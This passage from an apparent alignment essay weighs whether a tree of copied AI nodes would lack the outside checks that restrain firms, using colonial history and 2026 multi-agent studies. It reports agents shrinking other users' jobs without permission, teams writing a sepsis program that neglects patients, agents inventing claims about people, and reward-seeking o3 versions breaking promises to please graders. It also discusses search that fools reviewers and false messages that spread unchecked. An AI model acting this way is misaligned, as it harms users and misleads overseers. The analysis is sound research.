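Another researcher gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The residents spent hours each week negotiating rules about walks and take-out food. They then agreed that each person could do as they liked, estimate the infection risk they had taken, and pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. Everyone trusted the others to report honestly, and most of the negotiation stopped. The charge saved time even though nobody was trying to cheat. But the housemates presumably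 still wanted different things, so this is not a pure case of a shared goal.

A tree would need some substitute. A node high in the tree could set its own prices and pass them down. Suppose the node planning construction of a transit line can save $10 million by closing a shopping street for a year. Without such prices, it would probably close the street. If it is instructed to count each month of closure as a $1 million cost, it will keep the street open, because the $12 million cost exceeds the saving.

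Some node has to produce the $1 million figure, however. Market prices reflect the choices of many people who lose money when they misjudge, while a node can only estimate what a month of closure would cost the shops. Wei Dai answers that a tree has almost unlimited free labor for such estimates. A tree could also look up the market prices of steel and labor, but no market prices its own nodes' time. If it assigns a thousand nodes to ticket sales and three to the poorly surveyed ground under a tunnel, no price will rise to reveal the mistake.

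### How much the absence of markets matters

Law and exposure mostly push firms toward less harm, so a forecast for a tree should allow for their absence. Competition can either reduce harm or increase it. Without competition, a tree could be safer than a firm on harm to outsiders and undiscovered deception, but worse on visible faults. It is unclear which effect is larger, which makes the forecast less certain but gives no strong reason to lower it. The absence of markets is therefore a weaker reason to discount firms' record than the absence of courts or of anyone who could expose misconduct.

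This judgment would change if competition were found to greatly reduce harm to third parties even where enforcement is weak and customers know little. The tariff study points in that direction, but someone would have to repeat it with independent measurements of pollution in places with few inspectors. The judgment would also change if large groups with a shared goal were found to cause disasters regularly because, without prices, they put too little effort into the parts of a problem that turn out to be dangerous.

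## How organizations behaved when outside checks were weak

The studies of inspections, audits, newspapers and tariffs all compare organizations that outsiders could already see and punish. Organizations that faced very few such outsiders help show how much firms' behavior depends on them. The best-documented examples are colonial, because a trading company or a king could govern millions of people thousands of miles from any court or newspaper that might have objected.

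### The East India Company in Bengal

The East India Company was a London trading company with shareholders, directors and its own army. In 1765, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal, in eastern India. Local officials still ran the courts and police for the nawab, the province's governor, but the Company had defeated two nawabs in battle, and the new one could not restrain it.

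Parliament could have restrained the Company, but it had little information and some reason not to look for more. Company employees came home rich and bought seats in the House of Commons. Shareholders collected a dividend of 12.5 percent in 1767, and one member of Parliament hoped the new wealth would relieve the public at home. Calcutta, the Company's headquarters in Bengal, had no printed newspaper until 1780. The merchant William Bolts, who had made a fortune in Bengal, quarreled with the Company's council there until he was deported to England in 1768. *Indian Antiquary Vol 46* (1917) recounts that Bolts then published attacks on the Company's rule, and that the cost of publishing them and fighting the directors' lawsuit nearly ruined him.

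A famine followed in 1769 and 1770. *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (Hunter, 1868) reconstructs it from the Company's own letters. The rains stopped early in September 1769, and the main rice crop withered. District officials sent warnings, but they had predicted disaster so often that the governor, Harry Verelst, declined to pass them on. Verelst left office that December without telling the directors in London what was coming. In late January his successor, John Cartier, proposed a slight tax cut for one district, but ten days later he reported that revenue was holding up.

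In April 1770, after a poor spring harvest, the Council raised the land tax by 10 percent for the coming year, on the advice of its Indian finance minister. By the second week of May, it reported that more than a third of the people in Purneah district had died. Revenue rose from £1,380,269 to £1,524,567 in the famine year. The Council paid for some free rice, but it also bought large stocks for its army, and some of its employees set up local grain monopolies. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, acknowledged that tax collectors had used violence to keep revenue up, according to *Great Bengal famine of 1770*, an encyclopedia entry.

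Estimates of the dead range from about one million to ten million. The higher figures are doubtful because nobody kept population records outside Calcutta.

The Company did not cause the drought, and other rulers of Bengal had presided over famines too. The clearest evidence against the Company is that it departed from normal practice. According to Hunter, governments of the time commonly cut taxes after a bad harvest, but in 1769–70 the Council did so in only a few cases, although its officials kept proposing it. The Council distrusted those officials partly because they had a motive to exaggerate how bad the harvest was, since collecting the full tax was more impressive in a bad year. The people in the Company who had this information could appeal only to the Council and the directors.

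Letters describing the famine appeared in London newspapers in 1771. Parliament began an inquiry the next year, though the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee* (1773) opens with the committee's admission that it could not get through all the material. The Regulating Act of 1773 made the directors show ministers their correspondence from India and led to a supreme court in Calcutta. Pitt's India Act of 1784 created a government board that could overrule the directors. Parliament thus gained access to the company's information in 1773 and most of its power over the company in 1784. It also tried to hold an individual responsible by impeaching Hastings, but the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795.

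These checks probably made it harder for employees to enrich themselves, but they did not prevent famine. Another severe famine struck Bengal and Orissa in 1866, decades after the government of India became answerable to Parliament. Hunter, writing two years later, thought it was still as hard as before for the central government to learn in time how badly people were suffering.

### The Congo Free State

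King Leopold II of Belgium faced even less outside restraint in Central Africa. The introduction to an online edition of Casement's *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement, on the Administration of the Congo Free State* explains that Leopold spent much of his own fortune on the territory and persuaded the great powers to award it to his association at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. He ruled it personally, without answering to the Belgian parliament. The state demanded labor as a tax, and much of that labor went into gathering rubber. Soldiers and armed guards enforced the demand by taking hostages, flogging and killing. Nobody counted the dead, but estimates often run into the millions.

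The British government published its evidence as Casement (1904), *Correspondence and Report from His Majesty's Consul at Boma*. The volume begins with a letter from Lord Cromer, the British official who dominated the government of Egypt. In January 1903, Cromer traveled up a stretch of the Nile where the Congo state held the western bank and Britain held the eastern bank and the islands. He saw many villages on the British side and none on the Congo side. An officer at one Congo station said the nearest village was seven hours away. Cromer had heard that the state's soldiers were free to plunder and rarely paid for supplies.

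This comparison is close to a natural experiment, because people on both banks had suffered from the same slave raiders a few years before. But Cromer's visit was hurried, he relied partly on hearsay, and he had an interest in praising British rule. Outside checks were also not the only difference between the two governments. Cromer thought the Congo state ran almost entirely on commercial principles, which would give its officials a stronger motive to take whatever they could.

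The Congo government replied on September 12, 1903, after Britain raised the accusations with the other powers. It denied that the Berlin treaty gave anyone a right to intervene in its internal affairs. It agreed that crimes occurred, as in every colony, but said its own courts punished them. It attributed the campaign to envy of its exports, which had grown from 10 million francs in 1895 to 50 million in 1902, and dismissed one critic as a former employee it had judged unfit for service. It pointed out that Roger Casement, the British consul, did not seem to support the accusations, and quoted a friendly letter he had written to its governor-general two years earlier.

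Three days later, Casement returned from a three-month journey up the Congo River. He telegraphed London that he had "convincing evidence of shocking misgovernment and wholesale oppression", according to *The eyes of another race*, an edition of his report and diary. Parliament received the report in February 1904. A long press campaign followed, and Belgium annexed the territory in 1908.

In August 1903, while Casement was still traveling, the British government admitted it did not know precisely how far the accusations were true. It had kept consuls in the region since 1888, but their presence had not settled the question. Somebody independent had to travel into the interior, talk to the people there and publish the result. Even then, Britain could not prosecute anyone, and Leopold never faced a court. Publicity and diplomatic pressure took more than four years to end his rule, and annexation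 made the colony answerable to a parliament elected by voters in Belgium.

### Groups that police themselves

Other groups restrain their members with little help from the state. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied commons, resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation canals that many people share and can easily overuse. She and her collaborators screened more than 500 case studies and found many groups that had prevented overuse themselves, although economists had often assumed that users would ruin a commons unless a government or a private owner stopped them. In every self-organized system Ostrom's team analyzed, users had decided who could take water, fish or wood and how much, and they watched one another and punished those who broke the rules. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a larger share than among the 12 run by government agencies.

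In laboratory versions, eight people decided how many tokens to put into a shared resource. The group earned the most if it put in 36 in total. Standard theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and players who could not talk to one another put in even more. Groups that could talk and chose to set up their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible earnings after subtracting the fines.

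A field experiment in Colombia suggests that a weak external check can be worse than none. Villagers played a similar game about harvesting a forest. Those under an outside rule, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round, took more than those who had no such rule but could talk face to face. Outside rules may discourage voluntary cooperation. If so, the studies of law partly measure how one kind of restraint replaces another.

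Diamond dealers in New York have a more formal system. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein 1992) describes a club of about 2,000 dealers who could make a binding sale with a handshake and two words of Yiddish. A lawsuit could tie up a dealer's money for up to three years, and courts rarely compensated for the lost business, so the club required members to bring disputes to its own arbitrators. The arbitrators received about 150 cases a year and ruled on only 30 to 40. They kept the result secret if the loser paid promptly. If not, the club posted the dealer's picture on its wall and informed the other diamond exchanges around the world. It could also suspend or expel the dealer, and a rabbinical court could ban an Orthodox member from the Jewish community.

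It would be a mistake to conclude that these people live without external checks. A single farmer or dealer does not control the neighbors or the club, and they can find out about cheating and make the cheat pay. For each member, the group meets all four conditions of an external check. Bernstein attributes the discipline mainly to dealers' fear of losing their reputation, and applies a model by the economist Robert Sugden to explain it. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a dealer c, that a partner's cooperation is worth b to the dealer, and that the two will deal again with probability p. A dealer who cheats saves c today but loses b if they meet again. Honesty pays when

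p × b > c.

If cheating saves a firm $1,000 and its partner's cooperation is worth $4,000, honesty is more profitable whenever the chance of dealing again is above one in four. A node in an amplification tree answers one question and stops, so it has no chance of dealing again and the threat of a bad reputation can't deter it. It also keeps no earnings, so it has no reason to cheat for profit, and its only reason to be honest is the character it copied.

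The wider group has external checks too. Ostrom found that commons were more likely to last when the government recognized the users' right to make their own rules. New York courts enforce the diamond club's agreement to arbitrate and can cancel an arbitration judgment if the procedure was unfair. In one case, a court ordered an independent arbitrator because the club's members might have been biased. The Federal Trade Commission investigated the club after it tried to drive out a dealer who published a price list, and the club eventually took the dealer back.

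Both kinds of group also exist to protect their own members. Irrigators punish a neighbor who takes too much water because they need it themselves, but that need gives them no reason to protect a village downstream. The diamond club made dealers pay one another, but its secrecy also helped keep out competitors and regulators. Richman reports in *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* that outside scrutiny of the trade's secretive networks came later, from consumers who wanted political oversight. The people who suffered most in Bengal and the Congo were also not members of the organization that harmed them. Self-policing is therefore good evidence that a group can stop harm among its members without a court, but much weaker evidence that it will spare outsiders.

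A tree's nodes could imitate some of this by watching one another's work. But Ostrom and her collaborators also found that, in line with the gloomy prediction, cooperation tended to fail among people who did not know one another, could not communicate effectively and so could not develop agreements, norms or punishments. Nodes that exchange only brief questions and answers are similarly isolated, but they share a task, which may leave them with less to disagree about.

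### Limits inside firms

Internal limits, rather than outside checks, could explain the good record of most firms. The alignment researchers who reject the slogan that corporations are already superintelligences describe three such limits, alongside the outside pressures discussed earlier.

People inside a firm would refuse to take part in sufficiently extreme acts. These researchers argue that even a tobacco company consists of people who might object to a plan to turn everyone, including themselves, into paperclips. (Making paperclips is a standard example of a pointless goal that a powerful AI system might pursue.) It is plausible that people would refuse to help cause human extinction, but they can go along with very extreme acts short of that. Tax collectors in Bengal and soldiers in the Congo carried out orders that killed people in front of them.

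Refusal could be more reliable in a tree than in a firm if the original person is decent, because a firm can replace an accountant who refuses to falsify the books, while a tree can only ask another copy of the same person. But a node has to recognize what it is being asked to do. The Council in Calcutta saw revenue totals more clearly than starving villages, and a node asked to compare two tax rates might see only the totals. If a node does refuse, the node above might, without bad intent, reword the question until the part that caused the refusal is gone. Employees also have their own lives to protect, whereas a node will stop running whatever happens.

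A firm's staff also have differing interests. An executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison, and there are limits to what directors will do to keep their company in business. The fear of prison is an external check that works through the executive's own interests, so it would disappear in a self-contained tree. Most of the other differences would shrink too, because identical copies have the same character and almost no private life to protect.

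Such differences can matter. Company officials in Calcutta sent the directors only one serious warning of famine in 1769. Cartier, then second in the Council, signed it, but Verelst did not, and Hunter thought the omission was probably deliberate. If Cartier had been a copy of Verelst, the directors might have received no serious warning. Nodes in an amplification tree could still disagree because they see different parts of a problem, but a node has no reason to keep resisting once the root rejects its advice.

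Finally, corporate strategy is often worse than what the firm's smartest employee would have chosen. The same researchers imagine a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at Go in 2010. It could have its best player compete, but thousands of other employees would hardly improve that player's moves. The chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against a large crowd of people on the internet. By contrast, engineers can divide the work of designing an airliner, and Boeing's best aircraft is far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. If strategy is more like Go, a firm cannot plot much better than its best strategist could alone.

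Of these limits, poor strategy has the best chance of carrying over to a tree. Every node is the same person with little time, so the tree has no exceptional strategist to put in charge. But amplification is an attempt to remove this limit, and a distilled model may solve problems without splitting them. Poor strategy also protects only against harm that requires good strategy. The Council did not need good strategy to raise a tax during a famine, and Cromer thought the Congo state's policy was shortsighted even as a way of making money.

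The internal limits described here also existed in Bengal and the Congo. Both organizations were made up of people who disagreed with one another and often planned badly, yet both did enormous harm. Internal limits therefore cannot fully explain why ordinary firms behave tolerably well toward outsiders. They may still explain part of it, especially why firms do not cause harm so extreme that it would destroy their own staff.

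### Which cases historians record

People remember the East India Company and the Congo Free State because of the harm they did, so the two are not a random sample of organizations without outside checks. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 such organizations existed and 20 caused a disaster. If historians study 15 of those 20 but only 4 of the other 80, then 15 of the 19 organizations they study, or 79 percent, will have caused a disaster. A reader who treated those 19 as representative would overestimate the true rate of 20 percent almost fourfold.

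Missing records can have the opposite effect. James Mill's standard history of British India gave the famine of 1769–70 barely five lines. Officials who investigated the famine of 1866 looked for details of the earlier one and found almost none. Hunter recovered the story only because the Company had kept its letters. An organization that caused similar harm without writing anything down might not appear among the 20 disasters. The evidence for self-policing is also selective, because a fishery that collapsed centuries ago is less likely to have left a group of fishers for a researcher to interview.

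In the earlier illustrative calculation, one bad record without outside checks would lower the probability that an organization is safe on its own from 50 percent to 5 percent. A modest shift is more reasonable here, because the calculation does not account for choosing a case because it ended in disaster. These cases make it more likely than not that organizations depend heavily on external checks to prevent harm to outsiders, but the evidence from commons and diamond dealers weighs against extending this conclusion to harm among members.

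The shift should be smaller still for a tree. The Company profited from revenue and Leopold from rubber, but a node has no money to gain. Both organizations also governed territory and commanded soldiers, so we cannot use their records to separate the effect of weak checks from the effect of having an army. A tree that only answers questions cannot collect a tax. If it recommends raising one during a famine, somebody else has to give the order, and that person may know about the starving villages or only what the tree reported.

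## Whether a tree of copies contains the pressures that outside checks restrain

Outside checks mostly restrain people who gain from doing harm. DuPont wanted to keep its profits from Teflon, the auditors in Gujarat their clients, and the garages in New York their customers. A node in an amplification tree has no profits, clients or customers. The third premise of the argument from absence still seems to be true, but mainly because of pressures that operate even when everyone means well. If only greed, rivalry and ambition needed restraining, the premise would be false, because a tree would lose little by doing without courts and newspapers.

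### Christiano's aim of leaving harmful pressures out

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Christiano wrote that misalignment results from "specific optimization pressures", processes that push a system toward some result whether or not its designers want it. His plan is to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them into a more capable system without adding any, and repeat. If both steps succeed every time, the system stays free of harmful pressure however large it grows.

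One commenter objected that the pressure obviously exists, because even people who delegate to other people run into conflicts of interest. Christiano answered that he aimed to remove the pressure and had not claimed to have done so. He also thought human delegation was a poor comparison, because human agents are pushed hard toward their own interests by evolution and by their own thinking. This answer works better for a trained model than for HCH, where every node is a person with that same evolutionary history.

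Christiano concedes that three pressures could cause trouble in a tree.

One pressure is deliberate optimization by the nodes, which a tree might need to compete with other AI systems. Where people sometimes solve a problem with an insight that nobody can split into steps, a tree could generate a huge number of candidate solutions and keep the one its reviewing nodes rate highest. Suppose that, of a million transit plans, a thousand are good and score 90 out of 100, while ten have a ruinous defect but fool the reviewers into giving them 99. The tree will choose one of those ten, even though they make up only one plan in 100,000. Christiano recognizes that such a search may turn up an attack on the reviewers. He hopes to defend against it by making the review much larger than the search, but whether a tree can review plans securely enough is an open question.

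Another is selection among ideas, in which some messages spread through the tree better than others. Wentworth has developed this worry furthest.

The last pressure is that the human whom the nodes copy might pursue harmful goals, either at random or only in certain situations. A firm that hires one such person has one dangerous employee, but if a particular kind of question brings out the behavior, every copy in the tree working on that kind of question is dangerous. Christiano said he was struggling with all three pressures but believed there were plausible ways to deal with them.

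Ordinary self-interest might also survive in a weak form. Another commenter pointed out that nodes near the top have powerful assistants and, with even a slight desire for personal happiness, might start trading favors and corrupt the whole tree. A node that stops within a day and never meets the same copy twice has little to trade, so the risk looks small unless nodes can hold longer exchanges.

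A third commenter was more hopeful, saying that real companies are only "moderately unaligned" because their executives understand the overall plan and small teams have little power. The commenter expected the same of a tree. But courts and regulators also restrain real companies, so the hierarchy may not be what keeps their misalignment moderate.

### Differing interests and persuasive messages

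Wei Dai, who has questioned Wentworth's comparison of trees with bureaucracies, thinks differing interests cause much of what goes wrong in organizations. In a firm, everyone has a reason to claim more credit than they deserve, so managers struggle to learn whose work was good. Copies of one person who care only about the answer would have no such reason. Wei Dai therefore asked how anyone could know from experience with human institutions that a tree would have the same trouble.

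Wentworth replied that organizations whose members mostly share a goal still have coordination problems. There were plenty at the startups of about 20 people where Wentworth had worked, even though people there generally did not try to manipulate who got credit. People also tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, and copies of a person would have the same reflex.

Wentworth's main example requires no bad intent. A node far down the tree ignores its question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the node above finds the argument convincing, it passes the message on, and the next node may do the same. How far the message travels depends on how persuasive it is, which is only loosely connected to whether it is true. A very large tree produces an enormous number of such messages, more than the summaries can hold, and the most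 persuasive ones reach the top.

Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but saw no good real-world evidence that it is enough by itself to make teams useless. Wentworth conceded that a tree of Wentworths would watch for it and might cope, but was much more pessimistic about most other people. Wentworth distrusted even this exception, because most people probably believe that a society of themselves would avoid the usual failures.

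The record of firms supports Wei Dai more than it supports Wentworth. In most well-documented cases of corporate harm, somebody profited from it. But this may be partly because plaintiffs and investigators look for people who profited, and seldom for a mistaken idea that everyone believed. Knowing that a tree lacks the most common cause of harm in firms also doesn't help much if the tree is far larger than any firm and has less contact with the world.

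### A tree with a million end nodes

Some arithmetic shows what the spread of persuasive messages depends on. Take a tree in which every node consults ten others, with six levels below the root. The bottom level has 10⁶, or a million, end nodes. If one in 10,000 of them sends up a misleading plea, 100 pleas start upward, and each has to get past six nodes, counting the root. If every node passes a plea on with probability 0.9, the number that end up in the root's answer is on average

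100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 53.

If the probability is 0.3, the number is

100 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.07,

so there is only about a 7 percent chance that even one gets through. Making each node three times as skeptical cuts the number of pleas more than 700-fold, because the skepticism compounds from level to level.

This assumes that each node judges the plea independently, but copies of one person tend to find the same arguments convincing. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 pleas would convince any copy of this person and the other 70 would convince none. The lowest reviewing nodes still pass on 30 percent of the pleas they receive, but now all 30 get into the root's answer, because the nodes at the five further levels of review find the same pleas convincing and stop none of them.

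Language models can act alike to this degree. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave one job each to 16 agents running on the same model and let them choose between two simulated servers. In one test, nine agents still had jobs to do in the last round, when server A could complete six jobs and server B two. All nine learned that A, which had been out of order, was working again. In all 24 groups that ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and knew A could recover permanently, all nine agents then chose A, so the group completed six jobs instead of the possible eight. Any one agent that switched to B would have been certain to succeed, while each had a two-in-three chance at A.

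The agents in that experiment each pursued their own job, and the result was waste, not harm. But the waste occurred because identical agents had identical information. For two other models, Ezaki and colleagues reduced the crowding by giving the members of a group different numbers, without telling them how to use them. A tree's designer could use similar methods to make nodes divide up work differently. It is less clear that an arbitrary number would help a node find the flaw in an argument that the original person finds convincing.

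Greater skepticism would also stop true alarms. If each of six nodes has a 0.3 chance of passing on a true alarm from the bottom, the alarm has less than one chance in a thousand of getting through all six, so the tree needs nodes that can tell true alarms from false ones.

Few of the checks that work on firms would help here. Penalties cannot deter a node that passes on a false plea in good faith, because it gains nothing and doesn't know that it is doing anything wrong. The threat of losing customers would not help either if the customers found the plea as convincing as the nodes did. An auditor or a reporter could help, mainly because someone with different blind spots may see through an argument that convinces every copy, and can check it against facts outside the tree. For a tree of honest copies, the lack of outside detection would therefore matter much more than the lack of outside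 punishment.

### Nodes that run experiments

A commenter on Wentworth's criticism proposed putting the human in a science lab, so that nodes could test many of their sub-questions instead of only discussing them. The commenter suspected that persuasive but false messages are especially dangerous in a tree because its nodes rarely test anything.

Experiments would help with the pleas that fool every copy. If a node insists that the ground under a tunnel is about to collapse, a few drill holes will show whether it is right, however convincing its argument. Wentworth would be a lot more optimistic about a tree that could run experiments, but did not think their absence would be fatal, because existing knowledge already contains far more evidence than any experiment. Wentworth expected that without experiments, careful nodes would spend a huge part of their effort making sure their reasoning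 matched reality.

Wentworth also warned that people with access to experiments tend to avoid tests they expect to fail, and to blame someone else's part of the work when a prediction turns out wrong. Copies would presumably do both. A partial remedy, similar to the Gujarat reform, would be to have one node choose which tests to run on another node's claims.

Even a tree with a good laboratory would lack an external check. Experiments are somewhat independent of the tree, since nobody in it controls how they come out. But a failed experiment cannot stop the tree or penalize it, and a node can leave the result out of its summary. Some claims, such as a forecast of how well a transit plan will work, also take too long to test, and no experiment can settle a value judgment. Unlike a tree that only answers questions, a tree with a laboratory can also cause harm directly, for instance by making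 something dangerous.

### Teams of AI agents that share a goal

So far, the nodes have been exact copies of a person. Christiano does not expect exact imitation to be feasible, and Yudkowsky asked how quickly a tree would become unsafe as the imitation got worse. Yudkowsky thought that an imitation just like Christiano but slightly less intelligent would probably still be safe. One that was merely good enough to fool human judges could have any harmful trait the judges could not detect.

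Instances of the same language model are copies of one another, though today's models are not copies of any particular person. Researchers can therefore compare a team of copies with a single agent that does the whole job, which nobody can do with people.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, simulated consulting firms and software teams. They based ten consulting tasks on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. They scored each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the published principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than a single agent on business value and much lower on the principles. People who rated 74 of the proposals without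 knowing their source found the same gap in ethics.

Single agents refused more often, which explains part of the gap. When some members of a team refused, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. But about 78 percent of the gap remained when the researchers counted only proposals that attempted the task. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while agents with a narrow one, such as financial projections, contributed without considering them. In one software run, an agent that had written a balanced news-ranking program approved a colleague's plan to maximize misinformation. This internal review failed even though the reviewer had nothing to gain.

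The gap varies by model and task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and a medical task but stayed the same size on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models, one of which scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

Some of the same researchers then looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), which compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both,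 because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

The single agents usually gave more weight than the teams to catching cases. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. More capable models therefore do not reliably make better teams, and a model whose team does well on one task may do poorly on another.

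Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed it was missing patients and tried to fix it. The table shows how many more cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, averaged over the five models. The last column shows how much of that advantage remains after a statistical adjustment for those three behaviors.

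| Arrangement | Extra cases caught, in percentage points | Extra cases after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The single agent's advantage almost disappears after the adjustment, as expected if the teams did worse because nobody tested and fixed the whole program. The adjustment alone cannot prove this, since careful runs might test more and also catch more patients for a reason other than the testing. But teams also closed the gap on average when given a safety lead, a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it. Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Diffusion of responsibility explained the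 gap less well on the news task.

This team is among the closest to an amplification tree of any group researchers have tested. It has a root and one level of copies that cannot talk to one another, and none of them has a salary, a career or a rival. It still produced a more dangerous program than one copy working alone. Christiano's three pressures do not obviously include this failure, because the programmers were just doing their own parts, and nothing pushed them toward harm except the budget, which the single agent also had. Christiano expects imperfect nodes to make many mistakes and mainly wants to prevent them from working toward something harmful, but a safety record also includes deaths caused by neglect.

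Outside inspectors can correct neglect, as they seem to have done in Californian workplaces where managers had overlooked hazards. But the safety lead worked without any outsider, which weakens the case that correcting neglect requires an external check. This remedy may not scale, because the lead could read and change every file that eight programmers produced, while no node could read the work of a million others. The study also tested only Anthropic's models, using tasks chosen from those where earlier work had found a gap.

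### Copies with different tasks

Wei Dai's argument assumes that copies share their interests, but a model's interests depend heavily on its instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. According to *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), which cites Anthropic's work, agents with incompatible goals like these can easily get into a turf war. A milder conflict could arise in a tree if one node were asked to cut the cost of a transit line, another were asked to extend it, and both could act on their conclusions. If nodes only send answers upward, the node above them is left to settle the conflict.

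Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people, using 77 scenarios in which users shared something scarce, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. In each scenario, they compared a single coordinator that served everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent. In the computing scenarios, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12 and 32 percent.

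Some of the behavior looks like rivalry. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Claude Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had better overall results than other episodes of the same scenario, so the agents may have been putting the budget to better use at one user's expense. In separate scenarios about group orders and bookings, Opus 5 judged that more than half of the Claude teams' runs included at least one invented claim about a person. The researchers did not compare its verdicts with human ones.

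We can learn little about a tree from these conflicts, because a tree has one user and one question. Two other findings are more relevant, and both resemble the sepsis team's failure to take responsibility for the whole. As the computing teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. In the clinic, where patients' information arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed to book some urgent patients in time. For 80 percent of these patients, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run.

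Again, simple internal rules often worked. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success at the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, better than the coordinator's 84.3 percent. In the scenarios about orders and bookings, a software rule made agents read their messages before placing an order. With this rule, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs honored the user's request, compared with 46 percent when the researchers reran them without it. But the right rule differed between settings, and the researchers found these rules by studying the teams' failures from outside.

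There is less evidence that AI agents will report their own group to outsiders. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes a lack of evidence that any agent tried to report or stop a swarm that was sharing ways to break into computer systems.

### Pressure that comes from training

A model can also acquire a harmful aim before anyone puts it into a tree. Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and training strengthens whatever scores well. The model may learn to do good work or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards good work, nobody can tell from the model's behavior which of the two it has learned.

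Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

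| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions also sided more often with the grader against users and developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership, with no grader involved, the preference changed comparatively little. The strength of the trend varied between tests. OpenAI's released models also go through safety training, so these figures do not measure how often a finished product would lie.

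A node that only imitates a person would not pick up this habit unless the person had it. But Christiano and colleagues expected many applications of amplification to replace imitation with training for reward, the kind of training Højmark and colleagues studied. A node trained this way might treat the nodes that review its work as graders and write whatever it expects them to approve. It would then have a motive to send the persuasive but false messages that Wentworth worries about, which an honest copy would send only by mistake.

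Such a node also resembles a firm that behaves well only because of outside checks. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and 13 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted results. A developer who tested it only under the first belief would see a good record but learn little about its behavior under the second. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking models to be least reliable where oversight is missing or flawed, because seeking approval there no longer leads them to do what their developers want.

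## What outside checks a tree built in practice would face

HCH has no external checks because it is only a definition, a rule that gives an answer for every question, and nobody owns or runs it. A working tree would run on somebody's computers. A person would ask it questions, other people would have trained its model, and a company would own it and be subject to some country's laws. The premise that a tree has no external checks therefore holds for HCH but may be false for any tree that people build.

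The table rates each of these outsiders on the four conditions for an external check.

| Outsider | Independence from the tree | Access | Power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who asks the question | Yes | Usually only the final answer | Can ignore the answer | None within the tree |
| People who train the model | Yes, but the developer employs them | Good, if the tree keeps its messages | Can retrain the model | Changes later nodes, not the node at fault |
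| Developer | Yes | Better than any other outsider's | Can switch the tree off | Its managers may lose money or their jobs |
| State | Yes | Mostly what the developer reports | Fines, and in Europe limits on sales | Falls on the company |

The person asking can be a better check than the table suggests. A city official who receives a transit plan can hire an engineer to drill into the ground under the tunnel, and the tree cannot control what the engineer finds. But if the developer uses the tree only for its own research, the person asking is one of its employees.

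The trainers' access shrinks as training proceeds, because a distilled model may leave them only questions and answers to inspect.

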